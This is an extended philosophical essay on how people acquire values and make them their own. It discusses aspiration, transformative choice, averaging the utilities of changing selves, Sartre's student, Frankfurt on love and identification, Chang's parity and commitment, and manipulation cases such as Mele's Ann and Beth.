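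But neither the boy nor Jane can tell from their own experience whether they are learning something or corrupting themselves. Calling only the good cases aspiration will not help either of them decide whether to go on. The gang may also teach the boy loyalty and courage, which are worth learning, while teaching him to hurt others. The philosopher Kate Manne and others want more said about the evils of aspiration, though The Point defends Callard against her.

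Callard assumes that there is some worth to learn, though she doesn't have to assume that it would exist without people. The two neighbours who invented a race round the village pond made winning it matter, but someone who moves to the village ten years later can still learn from the regulars what is good about it. Her account fits the neighbours less well, because they had nobody to learn from in the first year. Katsafanas notes that all of Callard's aspirants have people to imitate, and that none of them tries to appreciate something that no one else values.

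Even when something has value to learn, a person may only get used to it. By the end of a year Jane has paid for her classes, told her friends about them and heard the same pieces dozens of times. If a card trick can change which face people prefer, Jane could surely become fond of some poor music after all that effort. Her enthusiasm is weak evidence that she has learned what music is worth. The evidence would be stronger if she could now hear differences between two performances that once sounded the same to her, and if some pieces her teacher praised bored her for reasons she could explain.

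Many attempts also fail. People who cannot have children may try to see the good in a life without them. Callard observes that some come to embrace its freedom, while others never see it that way and feel the loss for the rest of their lives. Her own attempt at a career in classics failed, but she had begun to see the value she was looking for in it. She remembers feeling grateful to the scribes who copied the manuscripts over the centuries, and responsible for passing the texts on. A person can reasonably give years to something because of such glimpses, even if it does not work out.

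People's beliefs about interests may affect whether they keep trying. According to Stanford News (2018), the advice to find your passion implies that an interest will be easy to pursue once you have found it. Someone who believes this might fall asleep during her second symphony and conclude that music is not for her. Consistent with this, O'Keefe and colleagues found weaker curiosity among people who think of interests as fixed. Their experiments that induced the belief are more informative than those that only measured it, because people who already hold it might just be less curious in general. However, the studies all come from one team, so they do not independently replicate one another. They also tested people's interest in the laboratory, which is very different from spending a year learning to love something.

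### Choosing a life one cannot yet judge

Jane can give up her class after a term, but other changes are harder to reverse. In *Choosing to be changed*, McQueen (2017) imagines Julia, a doctor who has always lived in a small English town and is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. He uses her to explain a problem that the philosopher L. A. Paul raised in *Transformative Experience* (2014).

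Paul is interested in transformative experiences, which teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also change her preferences and perhaps what kind of person she is. Paul's examples include having a child, changing career and becoming a vampire.

People often make big decisions by imagining what each option would be like for them and choosing the one that seems best. Julia cannot do this because she doesn't know what working in Syria would be like or what she will care about once she has done it. She therefore cannot put a value on going and compare it with staying. Paul suggests that she instead decide based on whether she wants to find out who she would become, and calls this choosing for the sake of revelation. If Julia values such discoveries for themselves, she can rationally go, whatever the experience turns out to be like.

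Several philosophers, including Richard Pettigrew, have replied that ordinary decision theory can handle this kind of uncertainty. Julia might think there is a 60% chance that the work would be worth 9 to her, on some scale, and a 40% chance that it would be worth 2. The average, weighted by those chances, is 6.2, which she can compare with the value of staying. Others think she could learn enough from doctors who have already been. But Paul thinks that in big decisions people want to imagine their own future from the inside, and neither probabilities nor other people's reports would let Julia do that.

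Revelation also seems the wrong sort of reason for many choices. Callard objects that it does not distinguish between them, since the wish to discover new preferences would be as much a reason to have a child as to emigrate. Julia could satisfy it as well by entering a convent as by going to Syria. McQueen adds that other people have a stake in such decisions. Julia's patients in Syria might hope that she had a better reason for coming than to see how it would change her.

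McQueen thinks Julia should give more weight to who she already is. Her profession as a doctor and her commitments give her reasons to go or stay that do not depend on what being in Syria would feel like. Duncan (2020), in *Commitment and transformative choice*, similarly argues that existing commitments can often provide all the grounds a person needs to choose. This helps Julia if she already believes that doctors should go where people need them most, but it helps much less for someone like Jane, who has few commitments that bear on the choice and is trying to acquire one.

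Callard questions the idea that people make these changes in a single decision. Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, that people who become parents read about parenthood, imagine it and spend time with other people's children, and that the decision is one step in a longer change. Julia could talk to returning doctors, or go for a month first. This would reduce Paul's problem but not remove it, because a month in a hospital may already change her, and people cannot try parenthood for a month before deciding to have a child.

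### Averaging the values of different selves

Even if Julia knew exactly how Syria would change her, she would still have to decide whether to go by her present values or the ones she would have afterwards. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work influenced Paul, thought that a person has one personality before such a choice and another after it, each with different reasons, and that any answer arbitrarily favours one of them.

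Pettigrew faced the question when he was deciding whether to adopt a child. In his blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he answers it by treating himself as a group of selves with different values and deciding on the group's behalf. *Choosing for Changing Selves* says more exactly that people should decide using their present beliefs about what is likely to happen and a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. A utility is a number that represents how much a self values an outcome.

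Suppose Julia leaves her past selves out of it and expects these utilities:

| | Present self | Changed self |
|---|---|---|
| **New life in Syria** | 2 | 9 |
| **Old life in England** | 6 | 6 |

If she gives her present self a weight of w, her changed self gets the rest, 1 − w:

new life = 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

old life = 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

The new life scores higher if 9 − 7w is more than 6, so w must be below 3/7, or about 0.43. If Julia weights the two selves equally, the new life scores 5.5 and she stays in England. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.4, the new life scores 6.2 and she goes.

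Her present beliefs matter too. Suppose she thinks there is only a 70% chance that Syria will change her in this way, and that otherwise she will still value life there at 2. The new life then scores 0.7 × (9 − 7w) + 0.3 × 2, which is the higher score only if w is below about 0.18.

The answer depends heavily on the weights, which Julia cannot work out from the utilities alone. She also needs a common scale for both selves, since a 9 from a more excitable Julia might express no more enthusiasm than a 6 does now. And averaging can favor changes that nobody should want. If a drug would make her value a life of counting blades of grass at 100, and she values it now at 2, that life would score higher than her old one even if she gave her present self a weight of 0.95. To avoid this result, she would need some reason to give the drugged self almost no weight.

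Paul and Cass Sunstein noticed a related difficulty in 2019 with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the person approves of it afterwards. But if the nudge led them into a transformative experience, they may approve only because the experience changed their values. Pettigrew uses his averaging method to look for a better test that does not rely on the later self's judgment alone.

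Callard gives the later self much more authority, and the two approaches seem to suit different changes. If Julia comes back from Syria having seen something good in the work that she could not see from England, her later judgement deserves more weight, as an expert's would. If her tastes have merely changed, she has no reason to defer to the later ones, and averaging seems fairer. She cannot be sure beforehand which will happen, but she can ask doctors who have returned what good they came to see in the work, and notice whether they can describe it or only say that they got used to the work. If going and staying still seem equally good after that, she may have to decide by committing herself to one, which the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks people can do.

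## Making something matter by choice and commitment

Julia may talk to every doctor who has come back from Syria and still find going neither better nor worse than staying. If she then commits herself to going, she will at least end her indecision. Some philosophers think people can also make something matter by choosing it, loving it or committing themselves to it, even if it mattered less before, or not at all.

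### Giving style to one's character

Friedrich Nietzsche thought of this as an art. In section 290 of *The Gay Science* (1882), he admires people who "give style" to their character by surveying their strengths and weaknesses and fitting them all into an artistic plan. Through long practice they remove some of their original nature and add some second nature, and they hide or reinterpret whatever ugliness they cannot remove. Whether their taste is good or bad matters less to him than whether it is a single taste. In section 335 he writes that he and people like him want to become who they are, people who give themselves laws and create themselves.

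Yet Nietzsche also ridiculed the idea that anyone could be their own cause. In *Beyond Good and Evil* he compares it to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Galen Strawson quotes this passage to support his argument against self-creation. Nietzsche also doubted that a person has a self, separate from their drives, that could do the styling. In *Daybreak* (1881) he lists six ways to fight a strong drive, such as avoiding every occasion for it or indulging it until it disgusts us. But he says we do not control whether we want to fight it, because that wish comes from a rival drive.

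Nietzsche gives part of an answer in section 335, where he writes that people who want to create themselves must first become the best discoverers of whatever is lawful and necessary in the world. A sculptor similarly works with marble he did not make and has to know how it splits. If creating oneself means working on inherited drives in this way, it does not require being one's own cause.

Brian Leiter and Alexander Nehamas differ on where the plan comes from. Leiter, who reads Nietzsche as a fatalist, thinks that fixed facts about a person's nature largely determine what they become, including any efforts they make to change. Nehamas thinks that a unified self results from the work, so it need not exist beforehand to direct the work. On either reading, a character can end up with an order that none of its parts had, and the person can still have created that order even if earlier facts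 about them explain much of it.

In his 2025 talk "Conceiving Values", Gregory Salmieri likewise compared valuing to the work of architects and novelists. According to the Ayn Rand Institute, he defended the novelist Ayn Rand's view that people form their values by thought rather than finding them ready-made inside themselves.

### Sartre's student

Jean-Paul Sartre went further than Nietzsche's comparison with art and claimed that nothing settles what a person should value before they choose. In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, he describes a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to join the Free French forces in England to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his mother had quarrelled with his father, who was inclined to collaborate, and she lived only for her remaining son. The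 student could be sure of helping her if he stayed, whereas if he left he might help a whole nation, or he might get stuck in a Spanish camp or spend the war filling in forms.

Sartre argued that the student could not look up the answer anywhere. Under Christian teaching he should love his neighbour, but his mother and the soldiers were both his neighbours. Under Immanuel Kant's ethics he should never treat people merely as means, but he risked doing that to his mother if he left and to the soldiers if he stayed. He might have trusted his feelings and stayed if he loved his mother enough, but Sartre thought that only staying could prove that he did. Choosing an adviser would also have partly meant choosing the advice, since he knew which priests were collaborating. Sartre told him that he was free and should choose, "that is to say, invent".

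Sartre is too quick to dismiss feelings. The student could have learned something by noticing which of the two he lay awake worrying about, much as Daniel might from an old diary. But he could not have worked out what to do from even a perfect record of his feelings.

Charles Taylor argues in "What Is Human Agency?" that the example counts against Sartre, because the student is torn by claims that his mother and his country already have on him. If choosing created such claims, he could end the dilemma at any moment by declaring that one of them no longer held. He could also create an agonising dilemma about whether to go out for an ice cream. Taylor accepts that people may have to choose between claims when nothing shows which is stronger, but he denies that their choice creates the claims.

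Sartre has a possible answer in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). He argues that how people experience such claims depends on a basic project, a whole way of living that they have already chosen and keep up. In one of his examples, a hiker gives in to tiredness and throws down his pack. He could have walked on, but only by changing his whole attitude to his body and to hardship. Similarly, the student could stop feeling bound to his mother, but only by becoming a very different person, so he can't simply declare her claim dead. This deals with the ice cream example, but it relies on an original choice that nobody remembers making, and a three-year-old boy who loves his mother has not chosen to love her in any ordinary sense.

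A more modest existentialist could agree with Taylor that both claims exist before the student chooses, but hold that neither outweighs the other until he does. This seems the better reply, although it gives up Sartre's view that freedom is the only foundation of values.

### What love makes important

Harry Frankfurt agreed that people make things important to themselves, but he thought they do it mainly by loving. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he writes that his children are precious to him because he loves them, and that his love is not a response to some value they would have without it. He loved them before they were born, when he knew almost nothing about them. He uses "love" to mean a concern for the good of someone or something for its own sake, where no substitute for the loved person or thing will do. It need not involve warm feelings.

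Caring about something can make it important to a person without making it worth caring about. In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), Frankfurt imagines someone who cares about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. He is right that avoiding the cracks is important to him, because caring about it has made it so. His mistake is giving importance to something not worth caring about.

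Frankfurt thought that people cannot begin or stop loving something simply by deciding to. They can influence what they love only indirectly, for instance by keeping away from someone. He describes a mother who decides after careful thought to give up her child for adoption, and finds when the moment comes that she cannot do it. She still believes adoption would be best, but she loves the child too much to go through with it. Frankfurt argued that such limits on the will are not a misfortune, because someone who could alter any part of their will as they pleased would have no settled character from which to choose.

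If he is right, Sartre's advice may not have been much use, because the student could sincerely choose to stay with his mother and still find himself leaving for England a week later.

Frankfurt's account fits parents better than it fits music lovers, who usually think they are responding to the music's quality and may lose interest if it starts to seem empty. Frankfurt accepted that seeing value in something often leads people to love it, but he denied that love requires seeing that value first. On his view, people can discover that they love something and so learn that it is important to them, because their love made it important without their deciding that it should be.

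### When neither option is better

Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, suggests that accounts of love as caring leave out commitment, which is something people do. A middle-aged man may be committed to his morning exercises without any desire to exercise. A carefree bachelor who does not want to look after a dead relative's child may commit to raising it as his own. Both men can decide to commit to these things, even though they cannot decide to want them. Chang's theory of what a commitment adds starts from choices that a person's reasons do not seem to settle.

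Suppose a boatyard has offered Nadia's son Karim an apprenticeship, and a college has offered him a place to train as a paramedic. Both appeal to him. At the boatyard he would learn a craft and make things that last. As a paramedic he would help people who badly need it and have a more secure job. After months of thought, he finds neither option better than the other.

He may conclude that they are equally good, but Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, has a test for this. Suppose the boatyard offers him £500 a year more. The new offer is better than the old one, so if the old one was exactly as good as the paramedic course, the new one must be better than the course. But Karim still doesn't find it better. The test works like this:

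1. Neither the boatyard nor the course is better than the other.
2. The boatyard with a rise is better than the boatyard without one.
3. The boatyard with a rise is not better than the course.
4. So the boatyard and the course were not equally good, because otherwise 2 would contradict 3.

Karim may not know enough about the two careers. To show that ignorance cannot explain every such case, Chang imagines someone tasting lemon sorbet and apple pie, and asking only which tastes better to her at that moment. She finds neither better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better to her than the sorbet. She has all the information she needs, because nobody is a better judge of how the desserts taste to her.

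The lack of a common unit is not enough to explain it either. Nobody can measure a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement on one scale of well-being, yet the achievement clearly adds more to a life. Chang rejects the idea that the careers cannot be compared at all, because she thinks that choosing between incomparable things would fall outside reason, and people seem able to choose careers rationally.

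She concludes that two options can also be on a par, meaning that they differ in value but neither is better than the other.

| How the options compare | Does the difference favour one of them? | Does the difference have any size? | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes | Choose the better one |
| They are equally good | No | No | Pick either, for instance by tossing a coin |
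| They are on a par | No | Yes | Commit to one, or drift into it |

Others, including the philosopher John Broome, explain such cases by vagueness. It may be vague which of Karim's options is better, just as it can be vague which of two men is balder, and a small pay rise need not make it any clearer. Chang objects that if the matter were only vague, it would always be rational to settle it arbitrarily, which does not explain why these choices are so hard. Her objection is not decisive, because a vague choice can be very hard when a lot depends on it. But even if Broome is right, Karim's reasons do not settle his choice, so he still faces the question of what a commitment could add.

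### Creating a reason

Chang uses the term "given reasons" for reasons that do not depend on a person's will. When these are on a par, she thinks a person can create another reason by putting their will behind some feature of one option. Suppose Karim commits himself to making things that last. That was already a given reason to take the boatyard apprenticeship, but his commitment also makes it a reason that comes from his will, and this may be enough to give him most reason overall to take it. A friend with the same two offers might commit herself to helping people in emergencies. She would then have most reason to become a paramedic, and neither of them would be making a mistake.

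Chang compares this to giving a word a meaning. A teacher who wants a short word for "clearly written, interesting, and insightful" can decide that "glig" will mean this, and from then on it does, at least for her.

If Karim tossed a coin, he would have a career but no new reason for it. He might soon like boatbuilding a little more, as people in the experiments on choice came to like what they had chosen, but he would not have put himself behind it. He could also drift into the apprenticeship because the yard is close to home, much as Chang remarks that law schools are full of drifters. She thinks drifting is rational, since his given reasons allow either option, but someone who drifts does not create a new reason.

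A commitment is also different from a promise. If Karim promises the owner of the yard that he will stay for three years, she has to know about it, and she can then hold him to it. He can commit himself to boatbuilding without telling anyone. In Chang's theory, a promise gives Karim a reason because of an existing principle that people should keep their promises, whereas his commitment itself makes something a reason.

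Chang argues that commitments do not give us reasons through a similar principle, because to commit oneself is to try to make something a reason by willing it. If the reason came from a principle, Karim could get it only by attempting something impossible, and nobody who understood this could sensibly make the attempt. The argument depends on her description of commitment. A critic could say that Karim has only adopted a policy of giving lasting work extra weight, an idea Chang takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. She answers that such a policy would involve pretence, because he would be treating something as a reason whether or not it was one.

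Chang's view rests partly on how things seem to people. Suppose a woman is dating Harry, who is in hospital. Before she commits herself to him, emptying his bedpan seems to her to be the nurses' job. Afterwards, when no nurse is around, she seems to herself to have a reason to do it. Chang thinks the woman's commitment explains the change. Frankfurt could explain it just as well by saying that she has come to love Harry, so the example does not show that her will created the reason.

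*Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015) uses the same idea to give a different account of decisions like Julia's. L. A. Paul was interested in experiences that change people after they have chosen, but Chang thinks the choice itself can change them. One of her examples is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a life of luxury to volunteer in a war zone. On this view, Julia's commitment might already have made her a different person by the time she boards the plane.

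People can commit themselves without realising it. *Grounding practical normativity* (Chang, 2013) describes a woman choosing between painting and banking. She thinks of herself as a free spirit but has put her will behind financial security, and this gives her most reason to become a banker. If so, she could later discover a reason that she had created herself. But it is hard to see what would distinguish such a commitment from an ordinary wish for money, since the same behaviour would be evidence of either.

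### Whether such reasons are too cheap

If people can create reasons at will, they can presumably create bad ones. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised this objection to Christine Korsgaard, who holds that all practical reasons come from the will. He argued that on her view a Mafioso could give himself good enough reason to shoot his rival in the kneecaps just by willing it.

Chang avoids this result by limiting what the will can do. When given reasons favour one option, no commitment can reverse them. The Mafioso has far more given reason not to shoot, so he should not shoot, whatever he wills. She accepts that his commitment gives him some reason to shoot, but in *Grounding practical normativity* she says that having a reason is "a relatively cheap matter" if it can never determine what he should do.

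Even this may be too generous. Dorsey (2016), in *The Normative Significance of Self*, imagines a Nazi prison guard who admits that he acted wrongly but says in his defence that he was committed to Hitler's cause. His commitment does not count in his favour, and if anything it makes him worse than someone who acted on a whim. Dorsey uses this example against the view that a commitment is itself a reason. Chang holds instead that a commitment turns other facts into reasons, but it is no easier to believe that the guard's commitment turned any facts into reasons to help Hitler.

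Dorsey also returns to Sartre's student. Suppose he commits himself to his mother and buys her a good meal on a day when she is sad. If asked why, he will say that it will cheer her up. Her happiness was already a reason to help her before he committed himself, and it is a reason for anyone. His commitment explains why it should matter more to him than to a stranger. So commitments strengthen reasons that people already have, and do not create new ones. If a man committed himself to preserving an ordinary pebble, he would have no existing reason to preserve it that his commitment could strengthen, and we would probably think there was something wrong with him.

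In the student's case, Chang and Dorsey may disagree mostly about how to count reasons. Chang holds that one fact can be two reasons if it gets its force from two sources, so she can say that his mother's happiness was already a given reason and is now a will-based reason as well. On either account, his mother's happiness now has more weight for him, and nothing beforehand settled that it would. The two accounts do differ about the pebble, because Chang's seems to allow someone with nothing better to do to make it matter a little. Dorsey's has its own difficulty with the neighbours' race round the village pond, because their commitment to winning had nothing to strengthen unless winning already had some slight worth.

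### What happens when the will changes

Suppose in his first February at the yard, Karim is sanding a hull in the cold and no longer cares whether boats last. If his will created his reason to care, he can apparently remove that reason by withdrawing his will, so the reason disappears just when he needs it.

Chang accepts that people can undo commitments in this way and thinks we should expect it. A teenager's devotion to a prince comes and goes, and nobody is worse off. Ending a commitment to someone closer is usually harder, because the reasons that first led a person to commit may still be there, and other people may have come to rely on the commitment. They may be owed something when it ends, and Chang gives the example of alimony. If the owner of the yard turned other apprentices away, Karim owes her something for that.

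These are good reasons for him to stay, but they are given reasons. They would bind him just as much if he had only let the owner think he had committed himself. His commitment binds him only as long as he keeps it up.

If Karim stays at the yard for ten years, he may come to love boats, and on Frankfurt's account he could not then stop loving them by deciding to. Until then, commitment can keep him working through months when he does not care enough, provided he renews it, which love would not require. This difference would also explain how he could choose his work even though, as Schmidtz's account of choosing ends suggested, he could not simply decide to care about it.

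### Why commit to this and not that

Karim may seem to need a reason to make his commitment. If he does, and that reason comes from a further commitment, he needs a reason for that one too, and so he can never begin.

On Chang's view, if someone asks why Karim should commit himself at all when he could toss a coin, he can give the ordinary given reason that it is good for people to actively help determine what they have most reason to do. Since she does not think that all reasons come from the will, the regress stops there. But she thinks there is no sensible answer to why he should commit himself to boats rather than ambulances. Reasons do not guide that step, any more than they guide whether a startled person flinches or laughs.

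Taylor had a similar worry about Sartre, that someone who chooses between ways of living without any reasons is not really choosing, but just going one way or the other. Chang's position is stronger than Sartre's because it leaves much less to the will. Karim's given reasons have already ruled out most of what he could do with his life, and both of his remaining options are good. But when he commits to the boatyard, he has no more reason to choose it over the other option than he would have to call heads rather than tails.

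Strawson's dilemma still applies to Karim, who chose the boats while a friend with the same two offers chose the ambulances. The dilemma is about what caused Karim's choice, so Chang's point that reasons do not guide this step does not answer it. But whether the cause was temperament or luck, boats may now matter more to Karim because he committed to them.

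## What makes an acquired value one's own

Karim would say that his commitment to boats is his own. Suppose he learned that the owner of the yard, short of apprentices, had paid a hypnotist to plant it in him. His feelings about boats might not change, but he would probably wonder whether they were really his. Some philosophers think that whether a value is someone's own depends only on how it fits into their mind now, and others think it also depends on how it got there.

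### The willing and the unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt thought only a person's present attitudes determine whether a desire is their own. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971), he imagines drug addicts whose cravings are too strong to resist. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he gives in, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it. He could not have resisted either, but he takes the drug partly because he wants this desire to move him, and Frankfurt thought this made the desire his own.

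A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt's account relies on second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves us to act. A therapist who wants to feel a craving for heroin so that he can understand his patients, but does not want to act on it, has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls anyone with no second-order volitions a wanton, and he counts all small children as wantons. A wanton addict may have conflicting desires about the drug, but he does not care which one he acts on.

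In *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, Sripada (2017) points out that neither the willing nor the unwilling addict controls what he does. If only the willing one is responsible for taking the drug, as Frankfurt believed, it must be because his action expresses who he is.

Frankfurt argues in a later lecture, *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt, 2005), that a desire by itself gives a person no reason to act, only the problem of whether to accept the desire. A father who feels a sudden urge to kill the son he loves does not have even a weak reason to do it, because he rejects the urge completely. Frankfurt also denies Aristotle's claim that we are responsible for our characters to the extent that we helped to cause them. He thinks we become responsible by identifying with some of our attitudes, wherever they came from. So even if Callard is right that endorsement cannot create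 a value, it might still make an existing value one's own.

### Who endorses the endorser

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. Suppose the unwilling addict wants to be free of his craving only because his mother has nagged him for years. It isn't clear why this wish should count as his own any more than the craving does. If it must be backed by a third-order desire, that desire will need backing too, and so on without end. If it doesn't, being of a higher order is not what gives a desire its authority.

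Frankfurt had foreseen the regress and answered that a person can end it by committing themselves decisively to a desire. Watson thought this was an arbitrary refusal to go on. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes how Frankfurt tried to improve the answer. In one essay he compared the person to someone checking a sum, who could go on forever but reasonably stops when the results agree and there is no cause for doubt. Similarly, a person can stop questioning their desires when they find no conflict about where they stand, which Frankfurt called being wholehearted. In 1992 he added that such a person is satisfied, meaning they have no tendency to change their condition. Because satisfaction is the absence of a tendency and not another desire, no further desire has to approve of it.

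But someone can reach this state by hiding from a conflict. Peeters discusses the philosopher David Velleman's example of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks the effort to disown the hatred made him ill. Daniel could have seemed wholehearted about marrying a woman at twenty-five, when he did not know he was attracted to men. Frankfurt replied that identification does not require hiding a desire from oneself, as repression does. That is true, but someone who has repressed a desire can't tell that this is why they feel no conflict. James Stacey Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, objects more generally that the account fails because it relies on people's attitudes towards their own desires.

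Watson himself distinguishes between wanting something and judging it worthwhile. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would put forward, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life. The unwilling addict's craving goes against his values because he judges that the drug is not worth taking. He is judging the drug, not his own desires, so Watson does not need to appeal to higher and higher levels of desire. A person can question any one of their values, but only by relying on their other values.

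Watson noticed that an upbringing can leave people with feelings that seem like values but aren't. A man may feel that divorce is wicked, and feel guilty at the thought of it, even though he sees no justification for staying married. At eight, Maya felt a similar guilt about lying, before she saw any point in honesty.

In 1987 Watson conceded that people can commit themselves fully to something they don't judge to be best, because it is thrilling or they love it. A climber with three children may think he should stay off the Eiger and still be entirely behind his decision to go. It would be odd to say that his love of climbing is not his own. Watson's account also shares a problem with Frankfurt's, because a judgement of worth could be implanted in someone as easily as a desire.

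### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele described a case of implanted values in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many other things more than philosophy. The dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out which values drive Ann, and brainwashers to install those values in Beth overnight and remove any that compete. Neither woman knows about it. Beth wakes up with Ann's values and is as wholehearted about them as Ann.

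If ownership depended only on how a person's mind is organised now, Beth's new values would be as much her own as Ann's are. Many philosophers find this hard to believe and conclude that a value's history matters too. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that adding higher levels of desire cannot solve this problem, since indoctrination could have produced those as well. He holds that a person's values are their own only if their causal history is free of coercion and manipulation.

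Frankfurt maintained that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well with the rest of their mind, it makes no difference how they came to have it. In a note to his 1971 paper, he had already considered a willing addict whom another person had deliberately addicted, and concluded that the addict and the other person could both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light.

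A defender of Frankfurt could add that our unease is about the dean. He did Beth a terrible wrong, and we can say so without denying that she now values philosophy above everything else. But the unease would remain if a small stroke had changed Beth in the same way. Nobody would have wronged her, and her friends might still say for months that her devotion to philosophy was an effect of the stroke and not really hers. They seem to be troubled that the change bypassed everything she had thought and cared about.

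*Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025) uses a more extreme case, in which an exceptionally kind woman, who worked hard to become so, wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer and acts on them that morning. It is hard to blame her as we would an ordinary killer. Mele proposes that people are not responsible for an action if two conditions are met. First, their old values, for which they were responsible, ruled out even wanting to do it. Second, recent manipulation without their consent reversed those values so thoroughly that nothing left of them could help the person do otherwise.

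This condition rules out a certain kind of past, but it doesn't require people to have made their own values. Mele imagines Athena, who is magically created as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to drop any of them. He doesn't claim that Athena is possible, but if she is, she might be responsible for her first action even though she has had no time to shape her values.

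### Learning how one came by a value

Mele's condition is about extreme cases, and most people want to know about values they picked up from parents, friends or a church. Christman (1991) offers a test for these in *Autonomy and Personal History*. Roughly, a value is a person's own if they did not resist the process that gave it to them, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. They must be at least minimally rational and not deceiving themselves, and nothing may be interfering with their ability to reflect. The last condition matters because, as Christman notes, fierce enough conditioning could make people approve of their desires even after learning where those desires came from.

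Beth fails this test if we imagine her watching the brainwashers at work on the first evening, since she would certainly have tried to stop them. The result is less clear if she finds out a year later. The dean did not damage her ability to reason, and she now thinks that philosophy is the best thing in her life, so she may be horrified by his methods and still relieved that they worked. Her new values would be approving of their own origin. (Theories that ask what a better-informed version of a person would want can run into the same trouble.)

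Maya's upbringing gives the opposite results. When she was five, her mother switched off the television because Maya had lied, and Maya paid close attention to this and resisted it as hard as she could. If a child's resistance disqualified a value, few people would own their honesty, their table manners or their willingness to share. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asked instead whether a person would feel alienated from a value if they reflected on its history. Maya does much better on this test, because as an adult she can look back on what her parents did and feel that they were right, but the test is also easier for Beth to pass.

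Beth's earlier self therefore seems the right judge of what happened to her, while Maya's later self seems the right judge in her case. One reason for the difference is that Beth already had considered values, which the brainwashers overrode, while Maya at five had hardly any. Maya also had fifteen years to argue with her parents' rule, break it and see what followed, whereas Beth's values were changed in one night while she slept.

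Religious conversion falls between the two. In the Acts of the Apostles, Saul of Tarsus is on his way to Damascus to arrest followers of Jesus when a light throws him to the ground and a voice asks, "Why do you persecute me?" Within days he is preaching the faith he had set out to destroy. He had not asked for this change, and it was nearly as sudden as Beth's. But he passes both versions of the test, because in one account he responded by asking what he should do, and in his letters he remains grateful for the rest of his life.

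Even so, whether the faith was his own seems to depend partly on what happened on the road. If he met the risen Jesus, he changed his mind because he had learned something. If he had a seizure, as some doctors have suggested, then however glad he was of the change, it bypassed his judgement, much as the stroke would have bypassed Beth's. Christman resists adding such a requirement, arguing that if ownership depended on reasons the person knows nothing about, it would have little to do with people governing themselves.

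Conversions are usually slower, and the test is more useful for them. Suppose Helen joins a church whose members brought her meals after her husband died, and she later learns that the church trains members to look for the recently bereaved. She may not mind, since she did need the meals. If she learns that they also hid her sister's letters, she may begin to doubt everything she came to believe through the church. If she cannot bear to think about the letters, we cannot apply the test yet, because she is not reflecting freely.

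### The first self

Helen can at least examine the church's influence using values that she had before she joined. If we ask where those came from, and keep asking, we get back to a child who had no earlier values to use. Noggle (2005), in *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation*, raises the problem this creates for any theory on which a person's self has to authorise its own contents. It can be set out in four steps:

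1. A value is a person's own only if their self has authorised it.
2. A self can authorise something only if it already has values of its own to judge by.
3. The earliest self had no self before it.
4. So nothing could have authorised its values, which were therefore not its own, and neither was anything that it went on to authorise.

Since people evidently do own some of their values, the first step must be wrong about the earliest ones. Ownership has to begin with something nobody chose. Maya's pleasure in her father's smile was her own because it was part of what she was at the time, not because she had chosen it earlier.

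So no one's values are entirely self-made. Christman makes the same point when he denies that anyone is "a fully formed and intact 'will' blossoming out of nowhere". Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, goes further and suggests that without the influence of culture, family and friends we might have had no values at all. Galen Strawson's argument against self-creation also traces a person back to a beginning they did not choose, but it concerns whether people are responsible for how they are, not whether their values are their own. He could accept that Maya's honesty is her own and still deny that she deserves credit for it.

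The paradox does not rule out a weaker requirement. Once a person has some values, later changes to those values should come about through the person's own experience, feelings and judgement rather than by bypassing them. Maya's honesty meets this requirement and Beth's devotion to philosophy does not, although neither woman chose the values she started with.

The weaker demand, however, does not rule out a bad beginning. Suppose a sect raises a boy from birth to obey its leader and teaches him that doubt is a sickness. The sect largely formed his first self, and every later change goes through that self. Christman warns that manipulation can shape an entire life coherently, so we can't rely on finding a break in the boy's story like the night that changed Beth. We can compare him with a girl whose parents also teach her to obey, but answer her questions and let her visit families that live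 differently. Neither child chose to value obedience, but the girl has some means of finding out if it is a mistake. This seems a better reason for calling her obedience her own than anything about its origin.

### Grapes out of reach

People can also acquire a value through deprivation, without anyone trying to give it to them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are too sour to eat. The fox changes a belief about the grapes, but people change their preferences in the same way. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. It forms because wanting what one cannot have is painful, and the person does not notice it forming.

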